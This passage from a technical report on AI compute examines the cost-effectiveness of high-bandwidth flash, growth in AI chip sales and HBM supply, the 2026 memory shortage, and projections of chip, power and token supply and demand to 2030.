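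Yu and colleagues extended the flash's estimated life for Qwen3-32B from 1.0 to 13.6 years by admitting new requests only while 10% of the memory stayed free, so that old caches stayed in memory until their users returned. This estimate assumes the most durable cells. With denser cells rated for 3,000 rewrites, even GLM-5.2's flash would last only about three years. *FlashAccel*'s estimate of 26.9 terabytes written per decode GPU per day falls between these cases. Spread over six 512-gigabyte stacks, that is about 9,600 rewrites of each stack in three years.

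Heat is the least certain part. In Li and colleagues' simulation, a stack under a write-heavy load reached its 80°C limit at 202 gigabytes per second, an eighth of the read speed that Ma and Patterson list. Researchers assume anything from 20 to 160 watts per stack, and only tests of working samples can show which assumptions are right.

**Whether it saves money.** An, Li and Du (2026), in *When Is High-Bandwidth Flash Cost-Effective for LLM Inference?*, asked whether flash would let a provider meet the same speed targets with fewer GPUs. It did in 98 of 468 comparisons:

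| Workload | Comparisons in which flash saved GPUs |
|---|---|
| Sessions that users pause and resume | 40 of 108 |
| Short chats | 39 of 108 |
| Questions about long documents | 17 of 108 |
| Offline jobs | 2 of 36 |
| Agents using tools | 0 of 108 |

The break-even price of a flash stack, measured in GPUs, is the number of GPUs saved divided by the number of stacks added. For four users of Muse Spark Open, a Meta model with 816 billion parameters, eight stacks reduce the number of H200s needed from 16 to two, so the break-even price is (16 − 2) / 8 = 1.75 GPUs per stack. If a stack costs half as much as a GPU, flash saves money in 63 of the 98 cases where it reduces the number of GPUs. If a stack costs as much as four GPUs, flash saves money in two of them.

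The result for agents seems to contradict Yu and colleagues' result, but the two teams asked different questions. An and colleagues set speed targets for each user and kept active caches out of flash, while Yu and colleagues set no such targets and measured how long a fixed number of GPUs took to finish all the work. Flash may therefore help background agents more than agents a person is waiting for.

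An and colleagues' savings also depend heavily on their assumptions. They took 14 of the cases where flash saved GPUs and changed their assumptions about the hardware and traffic in nine ways. Flash still saved GPUs under every change in only two of those cases. They also stored weights in 16 bits, even for models whose developers released the weights in eight. A provider that used four bits could fit far more of a model into ordinary memory and would need flash less often.

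### What a forecast should count

A forecast should give full weight to the methods already in use, but count them only once. Measured benchmark gains already include four-bit formats, smaller caches and speculative decoding, so anyone who extends those trends assumes that similar improvements will continue. Some of these improvements cannot be repeated, since a model that has gone from 16 bits to four has few bits left to cut. Sparse attention probably has more room for improvement, because the number of tokens a model reads at each step need not grow with its context.

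Groq and Cerebras chips matter for forecasting how fast the best services will run, but much less for forecasting total capacity while they serve a small premium market.

A forecast for 2027 can leave out high-bandwidth flash. Forecasts for 2028 and later can reasonably include one scenario in which it lets providers serve very large or sparse models on fewer GPUs and lets agents keep their caches for longer. The simulations support that scenario only for designs that keep most of the HBM. Processing in memory and custom 3D stacks deserve even less weight until someone measures a complete language-model service running on them.

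## Chip supply and projections of future computing capacity

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Spending on the chips has grown roughly 1.7-fold a year, and computing power per dollar has grown roughly 1.5-fold. Memory production and electricity supply are growing more slowly, so the trend is unlikely to last until 2030.

### Growth in computing power sold

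*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, October 2026) estimates that new capacity has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. In January of that year, Epoch AI had estimated growth by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months.

The two estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods. The January trend includes 2023, when the H100 became widely available just after ChatGPT had sharply increased demand for AI chips. In the sales data behind that estimate, NVIDIA and Google chips sold in the first quarter of 2023 had the computing power of 117,000 H100s. A year later the figure was 693,000, 5.9 times as much. The October trend starts after this jump.

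The January headline also refers to total world capacity, while the October one refers to newly added capacity. This explains little of the gap, because both estimates come from trends in quarterly sales, but it matters to anyone who uses the figures. When sales growth slows, the total keeps growing faster than sales for a while. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the total tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, while new capacity was 2.7 times that of 2024. These figures imply sales of about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, 5 million in 2024 and fewer than 2 million before that. If sales grow 2.5 times in 2026, the total will grow 2.7 times, to about 53 million.

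Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026, but Google's supply was growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. Because the newer chips were also more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

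### How the count works

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) converts chips to H100-equivalents using their highest rated speed in formats of eight bits or more. A B200 and a B300 each count as 2.5 H100s, although the B300 is 50% faster than the B200 in FP4. A Rubin chip would count as 8.8 on the same basis, which overstates how much faster it is than an H100 at decode.

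Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell. For NVIDIA and AMD, You and colleagues divide estimated revenue from each chip by its estimated price. For Amazon, they start from two data centres that together hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, and guess that these are about half of the Trainium2 chips Amazon has installed. For Huawei, they rely on outside analysts, who disagree widely. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 AI chips, while SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. These uncertainties have little effect on the world total, because NVIDIA accounts for more than 60% of it and has disclosed more about its sales.

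Some of the chips sold are not yet running. According to Epoch AI, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were in use at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install, and only 12 million if they take six. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of the year.

### Spending and price-performance

Computing power sold equals spending multiplied by performance per dollar. Dividing its annual growth factor of 2.5 by 1.49, the sales-weighted annual growth factor for performance per dollar since 2023, gives spending growth of 68% a year.

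Other evidence is consistent with this. Epoch AI finds that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has been rising by about 70% a year, and that growth in NVIDIA's AI sales settled at a similar rate after 2023. Capital spending is the better check, because the sales estimates are partly based on NVIDIA's revenue, but it also includes buildings and other equipment.

The division is approximate because the two series use different units and periods. The sales series measures speed at eight bits or more, while the price-performance series measures bit-operations and uses the GB300's faster FP4 speed. Using the GB300's FP8 speed instead would lower average performance per dollar in the last quarter of 2025 by about 18%. Its growth since 2023 would fall from 49% to about 39% a year, and the implied growth in spending would rise to 1.8 times. If cost-effectiveness improved by 30% a year,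 Epoch AI's figure for the historical rate, spending growth would be 1.9 times.

### What limits chip production

Most AI chips use CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging processor dies and HBM side by side. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM, by value, in 2025. But they used only about 12% of the advanced processor wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut dies. The rest went to phones, PCs and other products.

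TSMC could therefore have made many more AI processors by taking wafers from other customers, but there was no comparable reserve of packaging or memory, so making more AI chips required new packaging lines and new HBM production. These shares depend on estimated yields, prices and inventories, but no plausible error in those estimates would eliminate the gap between 12% and 90%.

Supply at both bottlenecks has been growing quickly. CoWoS capacity grew from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. The HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. If HBM prices per gigabyte rose by about 16%, as they did on average between 2023 and 2025, the volume sold grew by a factor of about 1.7. New computing power grew by a factor of 2.7 in the same year, partly because newer chips do more arithmetic per package and per gigabyte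 of memory.

### Is total bandwidth catching up?

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, and that this total has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. Depending on which version of each chip is assumed, the total ranges from 68 to 75 million and the annual growth factor from 4.0 to 4.5, according to its notes on the method. The hardest step was separating the H100 from the H200, because NVIDIA reports their sales together. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to public statements, in which the H200's share rises from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 85% in early 2025.

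Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares this growth with growth of 3.4 times a year in computing power. Chip specifications suggest that memory is falling further behind arithmetic, although that comparison would mean it is catching up. An A100, the main chip sold in 2022, counts as only 0.32 of an H100, so it supplies 6.5 terabytes per second for each H100-equivalent. An H100 supplies 3.35 and a B200 3.2. The average for all chips sold since 2022 is 3.5 (70 million terabytes per second divided by 20 million H100-equivalents).

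Bandwidth per unit of 8-bit computing power has therefore fallen by roughly 40% since 2022. The 4.1 figure is higher than 3.4 probably because it describes a running total that began at zero in 2022, and such totals grow very fast at first. The January estimate for computing power came from quarterly sales, which don't have this problem.

### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM and the memory in phones and PCs are both kinds of DRAM, so a manufacturer that shifts production to HBM makes less of the other kinds. The market researcher IDC estimated that by late 2026 supply agreements and firm AI orders were taking about half of all available memory capacity, as reported in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

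IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. Cheap phones are affected most, since memory makes up a larger share of their cost. IDC forecasts sales of 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, about a third of the 533 million sold in 2025.

Suppliers have given few dates for an end to the memory shortage, and the latest is 2028. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity* quotes Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, as saying in February 2026 that there would be "no relief until 2028". This is weak evidence by itself, because Tan added "as far as I know" and Intel is not one of the main memory makers. But IDC's forecast that phone and PC shipments will fall again in 2027 also suggests that memory will stay scarce for at least another year.

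Processor manufacturing is expanding too. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

### Five years on a fixed budget

Suppose a developer spends the same amount on chips every year. The table shows how much more the budget would buy after five years if past rates continued:

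| Measure | Growth a year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, weighted by sales | 49% | 7.3× |
| FP16 speed per dollar of launch price | 40.8% | 5.5× |
| Bandwidth per dollar, long-run trend | 7.8% | 1.5× |
| Bandwidth per dollar, H100 to GB300 | 25% | 3.1× |

The uncertainty within the first row matters more than the choice between the first two rows. The first row's 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year gives 4.7 to 12.6 times as much computing power.

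The difference between arithmetic and bandwidth is larger. With 7.3 times the arithmetic and 1.5 times the bandwidth, a program would need to do about five times as much arithmetic per byte to keep the new chips as busy as the old ones. Pre-training could use most of the extra arithmetic. Decode with long contexts could use little of it, so its output would be closer to 1.5 times as high unless developers found ways to read fewer bytes per token.

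The 7.8% rate is probably too low for the next few years. Growth has been faster since the H100, though from a low starting point, and Rubin should bring another large gain. For growth over the GB300 to be only 7.8%, NVIDIA would have to charge about $94,000, more than twice the GB300's price, for a chip with 19.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

Much of the rapid growth in total bandwidth came from higher spending, so it conflicts less with the 7.8% rate than it seems to. At the $12,000 that Epoch AI uses for the A100, a dollar bought 170 megabytes per second of bandwidth in 2022. In 2025, it bought 190 with a GB300 and 216 with a GB200, an increase of 4% to 8% a year. Annual growth of 8% to 25%, which would give 1.5 to 3 times as much bandwidth per dollar after five years, fits the evidence better than either rate alone. Expensive memory makes the lower half of that range more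 likely while the shortage lasts.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), an influential estimate of when AI might transform the economy, assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 32% more computing each year, or four times as much in 2025 as in 2020.

The gain in performance per dollar depends on the number format. From the A100 (2020) to the B300 (2025), it was 2.2-fold in FP16 and 3.4-fold in bit-operations, based on Epoch AI's prices of $12,000 and $43,000. The A100's price comes from 2022 sales, and a higher price in 2020 would raise both gains. Cotra's 32% is close to the 30% a year that Epoch AI finds for leading AI chips, but well below the 49% for all chips sold since 2023.

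Cotra also assumed that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025. At 40% utilisation and $3.50 an hour for an H100, GPT-6 Astra's estimated training computation would have cost about $2.3 billion in 2026, so the assumption was roughly right.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) is harder to judge because it predicts that progress will stop between 2027 and 2035. It puts the limit for a GPU's FP32 speed at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion FLOP/s. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, is already in that range, at about 105 trillion.

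Even if the limit proves correct, it is a poor guide to the speed of AI work because it doesn't cover tensor cores. The H100's tensor cores already reached 495 trillion FLOP/s in TF32 in 2022.

In May 2026, Epoch AI forecast that computing capacity would grow two- to threefold that year, and the forecast has done well so far. Epoch's October estimate of sales growth was in the middle of that range. This was an easier test, since the October trend includes sales from 2024 and 2025 that were already known in May.

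### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI extends past growth to project that inference capacity for a model of fixed size will grow 3.4 times a year to 2032. At that rate, capacity at the end of 2030 would be about 450 times that of 2025. At the newer rate of 2.5 times a year, it would be about 100 times.

Spending is the first obstacle. Total capital spending on AI was heading for nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI. At 68% annual growth, it would pass $7 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would need to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep expanding this fast.

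Electricity is the second constraint. The property firm JLL expects the world's data-centre capacity to grow from 103 to 200 gigawatts by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026). According to Morales's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) also expects the power demand of AI data centres to double by 2030, with $4 trillion of spending. Spread over five years, that is $800 billion a year, less than companies were already on course to spend in 2026.

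The table compares four paths. Each starts with 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and purchases of $196 billion that year. Price-performance grows by 49% a year and energy efficiency by 40%. Each H100-equivalent initially requires 1.1 kilowatts, because OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts supported about 1.7 million of them at the end of 2025. In the first three rows, sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026.

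| Path after 2026 | Chip purchases in 2030 | Total H100-equivalents, end of 2030 | New power, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending grows 68% a year | $2.6 trillion | 2.2 billion | 570 GW |
| Spending grows 30% a year | $940 billion | 950 million | 280 GW |
| Spending stays at its 2026 level | $330 billion | 450 million | 150 GW |
| JLL's forecast limits new capacity from 2026 | $190 billion | 290 million | 97 GW |

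The first path is very unlikely because it would need nearly six times as much new power as JLL expects for all data centres. Even flat spending would need about 50% more new power than JLL expects.

The last path also fits poorly with 2026. Even though it assumes that AI gets all the new capacity, it would keep chip purchases near their 2025 level, and they seem to have risen by more than half in 2026. Either JLL's forecast is too low, or companies will soon own chips they can't run. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned of the second outcome in October 2025, describing "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" (quoted by Tunguz). The problem would be worst in the US, where, according to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up.

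Slower progress in efficiency would tighten the limit. In FP8, efficiency improved by only 28% a year from the H100 to Rubin. At that rate, the last path would reach about 220 million H100-equivalents instead of 290 million. This is still 11 times the capacity of 2025, because new chips perform more computation per watt.

The table leaves out memory. A B300 has 114 gigabytes of HBM per H100-equivalent, while Rubin has 33. Chip makers can therefore supply far more computing power with the same amount of memory, so an HBM shortage may limit the total number of H100-equivalents less than it limits the number of long-context users those chips can serve.

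The largest AI developers can grow their computing power faster than the world total for a few years by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. If both companies kept up that pace while the world total grew 2.5 times a year, a combined share of 20% would rise to 80% in about three years. After that, they could grow little faster than chip production.

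### Is demand outrunning supply?

Epoch AI argues that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold, so a shortage is likely. To estimate supply, it calculated how many tokens the world's GB200s and GB300s could have produced at the end of 2025 if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

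The calculation uses a roofline model with speculative decoding, adjusted to match 111 InferenceX runs of the similar Kimi K2.5. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their bandwidth, with 5 milliseconds of extra delay per step. Without these adjustments, the model overestimated measured speeds fivefold on average.

Epoch AI estimated demand in a scenario where every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's employees averaged about a million output tokens a day, and Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day, enough for 25 million tokens from Kimi K2.6. With about 14 million such engineers, demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

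Starting from the end of 2025, these growth rates give the following dates for demand to pass supply:

| Input tokens per request | Supply (output tokens a second) | Low demand passes supply | High demand passes supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2030 | 2027 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 2029 | 2026 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | Late 2026 | Already had |

The range is so wide that the type of request matters more than the growth rates. Long contexts point to an early shortage, but the supply figure for them is probably too low. Epoch AI assumes that chips process all 128,000 input tokens for every request, but agents' requests mostly repeat earlier input, which servers can reuse.

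The demand trend is uncertain too. Google's token count and an estimate for all providers both grew about tenfold in a year, but these totals mix large and small models. If most of the growth came from small models, demand for a model the size of Kimi K2.6 grew more slowly. Epoch AI acknowledges this and notes that efficiency gains can reduce demand by letting small models replace large ones, or increase it by making new uses affordable.

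Supply for agents may also be growing faster than 3.4-fold. Li's later estimate was 4.6-fold in a year, which is still less than half the apparent growth in demand.

Epoch AI predicted that a shortage would raise the price of tokens from large models while ordinary users moved to smaller ones. GPU rental prices rose sharply during 2026, and Anthropic cut some users' quotas at peak hours, but token prices fell. This doesn't rule out a shortage, because a price war like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic can lower token prices even when chips are scarce. Rental prices are a better guide to scarcity, and some had begun to fall by late November.
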